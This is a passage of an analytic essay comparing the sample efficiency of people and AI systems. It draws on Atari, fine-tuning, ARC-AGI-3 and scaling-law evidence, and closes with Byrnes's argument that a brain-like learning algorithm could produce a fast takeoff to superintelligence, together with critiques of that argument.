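so 0 means no better than random play and 1 means human level. The human scores come from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29. Breakout and Demon Attack account for more than a third of the total behind the average, so the median is a better guide to a typical game. The tester still won 11 of the 26.

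| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human tester |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 400 | 31 |
| Demon Attack | 22,774 | 1,971 |
| Asterix | 61,810 | 8,503 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,251 | 6,952 |
| Seaquest | 1,974 | 42,055 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 69,571 |
| Freeway | 0 | 30 |

The program did best in games that reward quick reactions and give points often. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only by reaching the other side. A person can guess the aim at a glance, but the program never scored. Private Eye requires a long search for clues and stolen goods, with few points along the way. Prior knowledge should help most in games like these two.

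Byrnes objects to calling this kind of learning sample-efficient when comparing machines with people. The program plays for two hours but learns from far more replayed and imagined experience. Byrnes thinks that experience should count, just as he would count AlphaZero's 40 million practice games even if nearly all of them could have taken place "in its head".

The published settings allow a rough estimate of the hidden practice. The program updates its parameters about 100,000 times, using 256 recorded moments each time. That makes 25.6 million replayed moments, or about 20 days of play, and the program replays each recorded moment 256 times on average. For every replayed moment, it also searches through 16 imagined moves to work out what it should have done. If it runs this search once per replayed moment, it imagines about 410 million moves, or roughly ten months of play.

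People may also get hidden practice. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) suggests that they may consolidate their learning while they dream or rest quietly. A participant in a discussion with Byrnes argued that nobody knows how much the brain rehearses unconsciously, pointing out that people who play a lot of Tetris dream about it and that solutions to problems sometimes come to mind unexpectedly. Byrnes doubts that the brain can replay memories without the person being aware of it.

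What to count depends on the question. An engineer with a fragile robot cares only about real movements, so two hours is the right figure. For anyone asking whether the brain has a better algorithm, the ten months matter too. Including them makes the program's result less impressive, but it doesn't establish that people need less experience in total, because the human total is unknown.

### People and language models learning the same facts

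Today's language models can't be compared with people from scratch, because people can't be given the same pretraining. Fine-tuning is easier to match. In 2025, Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, taught people and models the same invented ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess. Each statement about the ranking compared two neighbours, for example saying that Lincoln was better than Einstein. The learners answered true or false and were then told whether they were correct. One repetition had eight such statements, plus two fillers about an unconnected pair.

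People took ten repetitions on average to exceed 90 percent accuracy. Fine-tuned models took 35. Models that had the earlier statements and answers in their input, and so could use in-context learning, took two.

The learners then answered new questions about every possible pair. Some questions reversed a familiar statement, and others required combining several facts. People averaged 90 percent when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most would expect, and 86 percent when it put Presley higher. Fine-tuned models scored 79 and 73 percent. They answered the original statements perfectly but did no better than guessing on reversed ones, a known weakness of fine-tuned models called the reversal curse. In-context learning was more accurate than fine-tuning but less accurate than people, and its accuracy dropped more when the ranking was unexpected.

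The best participants had turned the separate statements into a single ranked list without being told to. They scored about ten percentage points higher than people who memorised each statement, and answered faster. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models, hadn't made such a list itself, but it answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland put one in its input.

The comparison favours people in one respect, because the researchers left 18 of the 72 participants out of the final test for failing to learn the statements well enough, while every fine-tuned model passed. The figure of 35 repetitions also depends on training settings that the researchers chose after only a light search. The models, DeepSeek 67B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, date from late 2023 to mid-2024, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length before answering. A current model might well make its own list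 from the statements in its input. Longer reasoning is less likely to fix the slow start of fine-tuning, which comes from how training changes the parameters.

### Learning new games in 2026

Tests on unfamiliar games show how quickly in-context learning has improved. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March to succeed the coloured-grid puzzles of earlier ARC tests. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. To limit the effect of prior knowledge, the games use no language and rely only on "core knowledge", the basic ideas that people acquire very early, such as those about objects and space. In March, people could solve every game, while frontier models scored below 1 percent.

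Part of the models' problem was memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories instead of losing them. The organisers now publish scores for two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while in the other it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The September figures in this table come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

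| Model | Standard set-up (percent) | With reasoning kept (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2 | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The number of actions is more relevant to sample efficiency than the score. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. Excluding players who didn't finish makes this baseline harder to beat. With its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 52 percent fewer per level on average. The organisers had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could solve the games. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on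 ARC-AGI-3*, the claim that people can solve every game means that at least two participants beat each one.

On these games, a trained model now has better marginal sample efficiency than a typical person. It is less clear whether this extends beyond the games. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but says the key unknown is how robust the ability is, and expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. The games always respond the same way to the same action, which real life seldom does. Marcus also complains that outsiders know little about how the system works, and they can't tell how many similar games it was trained on.

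Byrnes's objection about hidden practice also applies here, because the model reasons at length between moves. The run that used 52 percent fewer actions than people required a great deal of computation and cost $17,332, whereas the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

### Adding a skill to a trained model

Patel's argument about marginal sample efficiency appeared in June, three months before the Astra result. Patel writes that even if evolution could account for the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, it can't explain why a pretrained model needs so much more data to learn each further skill. Data companies advertise for specialists in work as narrow as turning old files into polished Word documents. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or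 twice.

This evidence shows what AI companies buy, which may be much more than their models need. A company that can afford a hundred experts has little reason to find out whether ten would do. It is also paying for reliability across millions of users' requests, which is a higher standard than being able to do a task at all. And the experts spent years learning their trades, so people also need more than one short course to acquire the skill.

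In-context learning is a more direct test, and its results contradict Patel's claim as a general statement. Models learned Han and McClelland's statements in context with a fifth of the repetitions people needed. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Aycock and colleagues later found that models benefited mostly from the example sentences in such a book and little from its explanations of grammar, so models may not learn from a textbook as a student does.

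What a model learns in context doesn't last, though, while a person who studies Kalamang still knows some of it next month. To make the knowledge last, developers have to fine-tune the model, and the evidence on fine-tuning supports Patel. Fine-tuning took three and a half times as many repetitions as people needed in Han and McClelland's experiment, and the models couldn't use the resulting knowledge in reverse.

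The gap also seems widest where pretraining helps least. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but that millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended tasks with robots. The person has been using arms since birth, while text contains little about how much force it takes to lift a cup. For a new programming language, the model is better prepared than the person, because it has been trained on more code than any programmer has read.

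Developers can combine the two kinds of learning through context distillation. They give a model instructions and examples, record its answers, and then train it to produce the same answers without the instructions. This makes temporary knowledge lasting. Because the model writes much of its own training data, the technique needs fewer human examples but more computation. EfficientZero V2 likewise uses extra computation to learn from less data when it practises in imagined games.

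## Whether faster learning means a higher ceiling

A learner can be much more sample-efficient than another and still have a lower capability ceiling. Language models learn far less than people do when given only as much text as a person encounters. It doesn't follow that a machine that learned the way people do would be far more capable than both people and frontier models once it had read everything a frontier model reads.

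### When learning curves cross

Two invented learners show how this can happen. After n examples of the same task, their losses are

Quick learner: 0.10 + n^(−1/2)

Slow learner: 0.02 + 10n^(−1/2)

In each formula, the constant is the loss remaining after unlimited examples, and the other term is the extra loss from having seen only n examples. The quick learner's extra loss is always a tenth of the slow learner's, but its constant is five times as high. The two learners' total losses are equal when 0.08 = 9n^(−1/2), which gives n = 112.5², or about 12,700.

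| Examples | Quick learner's loss | Slow learner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 1.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.132 | 0.336 |
| 12,700 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 million | 0.101 | 0.030 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 | 0.020 |

The quick learner needs 100 examples to reach a loss of 0.20, while the slow learner needs about 3,100. They need 10,000 and 12,300 examples, respectively, to reach 0.11. The slow learner reaches 0.09 after about 20,000 examples, a loss the quick learner never reaches. Someone who compared them on 1,000 examples would correctly find that the quick learner is more sample-efficient, but might then wrongly choose it for training on a million.

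If one learner does better than another at every amount of data, its ceiling is at least as high. But nobody knows whether people would stay ahead of networks at every amount, because nobody has heard or read more than a few hundred million words. Predicting what human learning would achieve with 10 trillion words means extrapolating by a factor of more than ten thousand.

### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

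Real learning curves cross too. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) analysed two simple methods of sorting items into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. Naive Bayes counts how often each word appears in each class, then combines the counts as if words occurred independently within each class. Logistic regression gives every word a weight and adjusts all the weights together to separate the classes as well as possible. Both methods then add up the scores of the words in an email and compare the total with a threshold, so they choose from the same set of possible rules.

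Their theorem concerns a problem with d features, which in this example are words. With unlimited examples, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes. But logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to d to get close to its best performance, while naive Bayes can get close to its best with a number proportional to log d. The result for naive Bayes requires that neither class is very rare, no feature is almost certain to be present or absent in either class, and few cases fall near the dividing line.

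Naive Bayes learns quickly because it estimates each word's frequency separately. The chance that any one estimate is badly wrong shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, so the number of examples needed to keep all the estimates accurate grows only with the logarithm of the number of words. Going from a thousand words to a million roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

The same shortcut lowers the accuracy that naive Bayes can eventually reach. "New" and "York" usually occur together, so finding both in a message provides hardly more evidence than finding one. Naive Bayes counts that evidence twice, however much email it is trained on. Logistic regression can learn to give the two words less weight.

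Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 public data sets, averaging over 1,000 random divisions into training and test examples. Naive Bayes usually led at first, and logistic regression then caught up or overtook it. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on data sets that were probably too small for it to do so. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extended the theorem from two classes to many. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, argued from their own experiments and simulations that the switch in lead from naive Bayes to logistic regression may not be so reliable in practice.

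An older result helps to show that most of the advantage in speed comes from assuming that features are independent. The statistician Bradley Efron compared logistic regression with a close relative of naive Bayes that doesn't make this assumption. It estimates how every pair of features varies together, which takes at least as many examples as there are features. Efron found that logistic regression was between a half and two-thirds as efficient as this method, a far smaller gap.

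### What assumptions save and what they cost

An assumption saves data if it makes the correct rule more likely from the start, as the earlier calculation from Bayes' theorem showed. But if it gives the correct rule a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can confirm that rule, and the learner ends up with the best of the wrong rules. If the probability is instead one in a billion, 30 bits of evidence can overcome it. A strong assumption therefore lowers the ceiling only if it is wrong and data can't overrule it.

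Image recognition shows that it can be hard to tell whether a built-in assumption limits how well a network can eventually perform. Convolutional networks are built on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and has to learn most of this structure from examples. The researchers trained both kinds of network on random subsets of 303 million labelled images. With 9 million images, a small vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that needed about the same computation. It did better with 90 million or more, and the convolutional networks levelled off sooner.

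Later work weakened the apparent match with the two invented learners. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, objected that many such comparisons had used weak convolutional networks. They trained a newer design on about 4 billion images, and it reached 90.4 percent on the ImageNet test, compared with 90.45 percent for one of the best vision transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had also found that well-designed convolutional networks were not inferior to vision transformers after training on a large collection of images. Neighbouring pixels belong together in almost every photograph, so building in that assumption may barely lower a network's ceiling.

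Reinforcement learning has a similar rule of thumb. Model-based methods plan with a learned model of the world, while model-free methods learn directly from experience which actions lead to reward. According to *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018), practitioners commonly believe that model-based methods need less data but eventually perform worse. *On the model-based stochastic value gradient for continuous reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that on the most challenging tasks, model-based methods often perform much worse than model-free methods that have unlimited practice.

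*Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes the lower ceiling to model bias, which is the usual explanation. A planner looks for actions that its model rates highly, and some rate highly only because the model is wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the program can then learn behaviour that works in its model but fails in the real world.

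This drawback isn't inevitable either. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) describes a model-based method that matched a model-free method's best performance on a simulated running task with less than a third of the practice. A simpler way of adding a model to the same program did worse than the model-free original. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* studies a control problem that follows linear equations, where methods that fitted a linear model were close to the best possible. The assumption of linearity was correct, so it saved data without introducing a bias.

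Nobody knows whether experience can overrule all the assumptions that human learning relies on. If it can, learning quickly need not lower the ceiling. If some are as fixed as the independence assumption in naive Bayes, a machine that copied them could stop improving at a level that a slower network would pass.

### What a data multiplier would do

The Chinchilla formula shows how much better sample efficiency alone would improve a language model. Suppose a new method makes each training token worth k ordinary tokens. Then kD replaces D, and the loss is

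L = E + A/N^α + B/(kD)^β

Only the last term changes. The table gives the loss for a network with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the same as Chinchilla.

| Value of each token (k) | Loss, 2022 constants as printed | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10 | 1.859 | 1.931 |
| 1,000 | 1.797 | 1.905 |
| 100,000 | 1.780 | 1.900 |
| Unlimited | 1.773 | 1.899 |

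With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, a thousandfold multiplier on sample efficiency lowers the loss from about 1.94 to 1.80, and no multiplier can lower it below 1.77. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the loss falls from 1.97 to 1.90 and can go hardly any lower. Using data better doesn't reduce the loss that comes from the network's limited size or the unpredictability of the text.

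That limit applies only if the network stays the same size. A developer who needed less text could use the saved computation to train a larger network. If each token had the effect of k tokens, the same amount of training computation would reach a loss that would otherwise require k times as much. With the 2024 constants and a k of 1,000, the lowest loss achievable with Chinchilla's training computation would be 1.86, from a network of about 2.5 trillion parameters trained on 39 billion tokens. This assumes that the new method needs no extra computation per token. The most data-efficient methods tested so far need a great deal, as with the Slowrun system that went over its text 960 times.

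A method that raised the exponent β would be more powerful than a multiplier, because its advantage would grow with the amount of data. With β at 0.28, reducing the data penalty to a tenth takes about 3,700 times as much text. With the 2024 value of 0.37, it takes about 540 times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues cite 0.5 as the theoretical limit for this kind of training, and at that value it takes 100 times as much. They urged researchers to look for ways to raise both exponents.

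In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) doubt that ordinary changes to a network's design or data can alter the data exponent. They argue that the exponent is about one-third for any model that uses softmax, the standard function for turning a network's outputs into probabilities, because softmax makes learning slow down in a predictable way as the network becomes confident. Different designs and data would then change only the coefficients, such as B. A data multiplier changes only B, dividing it by k^β.

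Liu and Gore's predicted exponent fits Chinchilla's training runs and lies between the two published estimates. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that diffusion models, which learn in quite a different way, have exponents similar to those of ordinary language models. But Liu and Gore say their hypothesis needs more testing. Most theories instead derive the exponents from patterns in the data, and if they are right, better data might change the exponents. Even on Liu and Gore's account, a sufficiently different kind of learner, which a brain may well be, could follow another law.

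Even a higher β would only make the data penalty disappear sooner. To lower the floor for a network of fixed size, a method has to reduce the size penalty or E. Halving A, an improvement in parameter efficiency, would lower Chinchilla's floor from 1.77 to 1.73. In principle, no learner could get a loss below E on the same text, but the value of E is uncertain, with estimates of 1.69 and 1.82 from the two fits. That difference is almost as large as the whole benefit of the thousandfold multiplier in the more favourable column.

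### Small changes in loss

These small improvements in loss could make a large difference in ability. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla and Gopher on many kinds of text and on each subject of the MMLU exam. On web pages, Chinchilla's prediction error was 0.667 bits per byte and Gopher's was 0.691, a difference of less than 4 percent. On conceptual physics questions, Chinchilla scored 67 percent and Gopher scored 49. In college physics the scores were 46 and 34, but in college mathematics Chinchilla did worse, scoring 32 to Gopher's 37.

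With either set of constants, a thousandfold data multiplier would lower Chinchilla's loss about two and a half times as much as the step from Gopher to Chinchilla did. That could improve the model greatly, but the formula can't predict which abilities would improve. Gwern made the same point about GPT-3 in a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, asking how anyone could tell what a further drop in loss would bring.

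Averaging is one reason for the mismatch. Most tokens in a text are either easy or impossible to predict, and only a few depend on understanding a difficult idea. Suppose a model used to give the correct token a probability of one in seven at the decisive step of an argument, and now gives it a probability of one. If such steps make up one token in a thousand, the model's average loss falls by only 0.002, yet it can now follow arguments that it couldn't before.

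### Data-hungry learners that surpass people

AlphaZero is the clearest case of a learner that needs far more data than a person and ends up far better. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that it had trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 140 million of Go. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. AlphaZero trained for the equivalent of about 240 of those lifetimes at chess and almost 770 at Go.

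AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a chess program already much stronger than any person, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. After their first thousand games, a human beginner would have been well ahead of AlphaZero, but that lead would have been useless for predicting which would eventually play better.

Mathematics provided a second example in 2026. In August, an OpenAI system produced new results with proofs that others could check independently (Taylor 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). In October, OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the model had attempted about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. These systems train on far more text than any mathematician could read, and they have solved problems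 that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve.

In both chess and mathematics, a program can practice as much as its owner can pay for, because a computer can check the results. The rules of chess determine who won each game. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof without human judgment, so a model can try a problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Mathematics fits this pattern less well, because a proof checker can't be used to identify which problems are worth solving, and the models also learned from centuries of human mathematics.

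Patel accepts that a learner with poor sample efficiency can still become highly capable. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would train that person, because a human life is too short for so much reading and one developer can work on only one project at a time. A company can afford to train a model this way because it trains the model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses.

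### Where data stays scarce

Greater sample efficiency does imply greater ability when data is limited and nobody can produce more. If only 1,000 examples exist, the quick learner reaches a loss of 0.13 and the slow learner 0.34. The slow learner's better ceiling doesn't matter in this case, because the slow learner will never get close to it.

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives particle physics and cosmology as examples of sciences with very little data. Cosmologists have only one universe to observe, and a simulation can reproduce only the physics its programmers already know. He also gives the example of software that has to adapt to a new user. People decide quickly whether a program suits them, and few would answer a thousand questions about their preferences first.

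Long projects have a similar problem. A company that spends three years developing a drug gets one result at the end. An AI system could attempt many such projects in parallel, but each would need its own laboratory and patients, and the first useful feedback would still take years.

Recent results fit this division, though they don't prove that sample efficiency is the cause. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their test, AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them.

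METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar gap in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the report, reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

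However, a task can be hard to verify and still have plenty of data. Many philosophical arguments have been written down, but no program can reliably identify the good ones. Predictions of large earthquakes, by contrast, are easy to check, but there have been few large earthquakes to learn from. More sample-efficient learning would help directly with earthquake prediction. In philosophy, a model might instead need better feedback, and a person who learned from the same poor feedback might do no better.

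Training on plentiful data can also help a model learn faster where data is scarce. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that networks trained on many varied tasks become much more sample-efficient on new ones, and today's models have learned some unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people. Having only a hundred examples in a field is a serious obstacle for a learner starting from nothing, but it may be a much smaller one for a model that has already learned most of what those examples share with other data. How far this helps with new scientific discoveries is unknown, because the earlier data by definition doesn't contain them.

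### What limits people

Machines have surpassed people at chess, but this may be because people run out of time rather than because the human way of learning has a low ceiling. Griffiths argues that human intelligence is shaped by limits on time, computation and communication. Even a hundred-year life lasts less than 900,000 hours, and each person has only one brain of fixed capacity. People can't copy what they know into someone else's brain. They have to explain it in words, which is slow and loses much of the detail, whereas a company can copy a trained network in minutes and combine experience from thousands of copies.

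These limits affect what people learn as well as how much. Computer calculations have shown that any Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions would fill an enormous table with little pattern to it. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side. Their method fits in a short booklet, but a person with a much larger memory might have no reason to use it.

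People may also stop improving before they reach their limit. Trying something new is more worthwhile for someone who will have many chances to use what they learn, so Griffiths expects people to explore less and rely more on what they already know as they get older. If so, an adult's skill levels off partly because there isn't enough life left to justify exploring further, and someone who lived for a thousand years might keep exploring for centuries.

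Professional Go offers some evidence that people were playing below their ceiling. Shin, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions became significantly better after programs surpassed them. Their brains had not changed, but they could now study games played at a far higher level than people had ever reached. So for decades, the best human play had depended on the available examples as well as the players' capacity to learn.

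A machine that learned as people do but had thousands of lifetimes of experience might therefore go well beyond any person. One reason to doubt this is that evolution could favour only learners that did well within one lifetime, so there was no selection pressure to preserve abilities that would appear after ten thousand years of practice. If our ancestors had seen only 1,000 examples of the task in the table, the quick learners would have survived and the slow learners would have died out, despite their much higher ceiling.

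## The argument from sample efficiency to a fast takeoff

If a brain can become competent on about 100 million words, somebody may eventually write a program that does the same. Some forecasters expect such a program to pass human ability almost as soon as it works. Their argument has five premises:

1. The human brain proves that a far more sample-efficient way of learning exists than the one AI companies use.
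2. People can find it.
3. It will run on modest hardware.
4. With a machine's speed, many copies and more data than a person gets, it will pass human ability.
5. Little work separates its first impressive results from superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

Byrnes holds the last four premises and a version of the first. He thinks brains learn from much less data than existing networks do, but he expects powerful AI to be cheap mainly because of his estimates of how much computation the brain performs. He also finds the term "sample efficiency" misleading, because people often do things that nobody has done before, for which there are no samples. Patel agrees with the first premise and puts people "on a different scaling curve altogether", but doesn't argue for the rest.

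In his 2025 essay, Byrnes guessed that somebody would find the new method in 5 to 25 years, and that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train human-level AI with it. He also guessed that it would then take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, estimates millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes expected the new method to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly within a single training run. In a 2026 interview, he again estimated a year or two, or less.

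Older versions of this forecast, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky's, relied on an AI that repeatedly redesigns itself. Byrnes thinks this could happen, but his forecast doesn't depend on it. In his version, once someone has a program as capable as a person, they can run it a hundred times faster and make a million copies that work together, without changing its design.

### Whether a better method exists and people can find it

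Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. He describes it as a nearly uniform learning system that starts out random and consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. The genome is too small to hold what an adult knows, and human brains have changed little since people lived on the African savannah, yet people have since invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple learning algorithm must be responsible. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers do, but the simulations based on them are still toy models.

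Knoche accepts that brains learn well but denies that they must use a principle AI researchers have missed. He argues that unfair comparisons explain most of the gap between brains and neural networks, and that familiar techniques such as planning with a learned model could close much of the rest.

Byrnes replied in the interview with a thought experiment. Over thousands of years, millions of people invented language, mathematics and science with no outside teacher. He doubts that millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for as long would do the same. Nobody can run this experiment. It also tests more than sample efficiency, because the models would have to keep building on their own discoveries. Byrnes thinks they can't do that while new knowledge stays in their input instead of their parameters.

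One objection to expecting a breakthrough is that AI companies have spent billions of dollars without finding one. Byrnes concedes that very profitable ideas rarely go unnoticed for years, but he gives some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. These are weak precedents, because companies weren't spending billions of dollars a year to improve suitcases or baseball bats.

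Byrnes adds that a simple idea can still take a long time to find, as with mathematical proofs that look elegant in hindsight. He doubts that language models will eventually find the algorithm themselves, because he expects them to remain research aids comparable to search engines and programming tools. Being wrong about this wouldn't bother him much, because he is concerned with what happens after the algorithm is found.

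Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same gap, arguing that human-level AI isn't near because nobody knows how to close the gap. Knoche presented this as the opposite of Byrnes's view, but Byrnes saw little conflict. The two views are compatible, because a method that nobody has found could be 25 years away and still cause a fast takeoff when it arrived. The fact that a problem is unsolved is also weak evidence about when someone will solve it, so Bouchard's argument supports uncertainty about the date better than it supports a late date.

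### How much computation it would need

A learner that needs little data may still need a lot of computation. Byrnes estimates that the brain performs at most about 10^14 operations per second, or 6 × 10^22 over twenty years. He cites an estimate of 2 × 10^25 for training GPT-4, roughly 300 times as many. The gap in text is far larger, with Llama 3, released a year after GPT-4, trained on about 150,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. The gaps differ so much because, on this estimate, a brain performs hundreds of trillions of operations for every word it hears.

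Even the 300-fold gap is uncertain. In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's computing power. At that rate, training GPT-4 took only about 30 times as much computation as a person's brain performs in its first twenty years. GPT-4 couldn't do everything a 20-year-old can, so neither ratio directly measures compute efficiency, but they show that little of the human advantage in data may carry over to computation.

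In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming card could run a human-level AI at all. This estimate assumed people had already spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient. The first version, which matters most for how a takeoff begins, could need far more hardware.

Byrnes's 2025 essay suggested that training would take a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022, which is 2 × 10^22 operations if GPT-4 is the reference. His example card, an RTX 4090, would need about seven and a half years at the rate he quotes, 8.3 × 10^13 operations per second, or nearly eight months at its highest rate, around 10^15. Byrnes allows that a single card might need many months, and he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a type of data-centre chip. Ten H100s could finish training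 in a little over three weeks, close to the couple of weeks he predicts.

A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that graphics cards reach such speeds only on dense matrix multiplication, which reuses each loaded number many times. Brain activity is sparse, and each signal passes through its own set of synapses. A program that had to fetch 10^14 separate one-byte values every second would need 100 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and an RTX 4090 supplies about one. A brain-like program could avoid this problem if its designers found a way to do the same learning in dense blocks. But then its hardware needs would depend on their success and couldn't be determined from a count of the brain's operations alone.

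Knoche thinks training will take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer card can provide. He points out that most known ways of saving data use extra computation, though some, such as the early training on cellular automata, save both. He expects researchers to use up those easy gains first and then need more computation for any further savings in data.

Byrnes answers that existing methods are weak evidence about an undiscovered one. Transformers and older recurrent networks already follow different scaling curves, so a brain-like learner could follow another. If he is right that people rehearse little of their experience, it must be possible to learn from less data without massive repetition.

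### Where parameter efficiency decides the matter

Even a program that needs little computation has to fit into memory. The table assumes that each parameter takes one byte when the program is running and about 16 bytes in standard training, because training also stores extra values for updating each parameter. Each card has 32 gigabytes of memory, like today's best gaming card.

| Parameters | Memory to run | Cards to run | Memory to train | Cards to train |
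|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 10 gigabytes | 1 | 160 gigabytes | 5 |
| 10^11 | 100 gigabytes | 4 | 1.6 terabytes | 50 |
| 10^12 | 1 terabyte | 32 | 16 terabytes | 500 |
| 10^14 | 100 terabytes | about 3,000 | 1.6 petabytes | 50,000 |

A learner with 10^10 parameters fits easily on one card when running, and a training method that uses less memory might let it train on the same card. If each synapse counts as about one parameter, a learner the size of a brain needs the memory listed in the bottom row. Moving the parameters to disk would barely help, because a fast drive that reads 10 gigabytes per second would take nearly three hours to read 100 terabytes once.

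Byrnes's guess requires a program with perhaps a ten-thousandth of a brain's parameters to learn as well as a brain from similar experience. The low estimates of what people remember make this conceivable. But current small networks needed enormous amounts of text or a larger network to teach them, and no network of any size has yet come near human sample efficiency. If brains learn from little data because they have so many synapses, the first premise undermines the third, because a program as sample-efficient as a person would be too large to run on hardware in a basement.

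A brain-sized learner could still appear in a data centre fairly soon. One of Knoche's readers expected hardware that could handle quadrillion-parameter models to be widely available in data centres within three to five years. If so, the learner's size would mainly restrict who could build it, rather than prevent it from being built.

### From human level to superintelligence

Byrnes writes that the owner of a program that learns like a person could improve it by adding neurons, running it faster, making it more curious, or merging what many copies have learned. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long reply to the essay, agrees that there is plenty of room above human ability. The program would not need more potential than a person on every task, because a million copies that never tire could outperform people even if each one stopped improving at the level of a very good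 scientist.

They disagree about how quickly developers would get there. Byrnes thinks language models became useful early because imitating people gave them much of human knowledge ready-made. A brain-like program would have to build its own understanding, as AlphaZero did from random play. Byrnes expects most of the difficulty to come before such a program does anything impressive. Once it does, a little more research and training should make it more capable than people.

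Greenblatt objects that an algorithm can be simple and still take years to develop. He thinks 30 pages would be enough to explain much of how modern language models work, but researchers needed many years to develop them. Early versions of a new method would probably be inefficient, so developers would first get useful results on huge computer clusters. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

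Another commenter on the essay gave an evolutionary reason to expect useful early versions. Evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that each helped on their own. A third commenter replied that engineers don't have to rediscover the parts in the order they evolved. Inventors developed the steam engine gradually, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might not get it to work until the last piece was in place.

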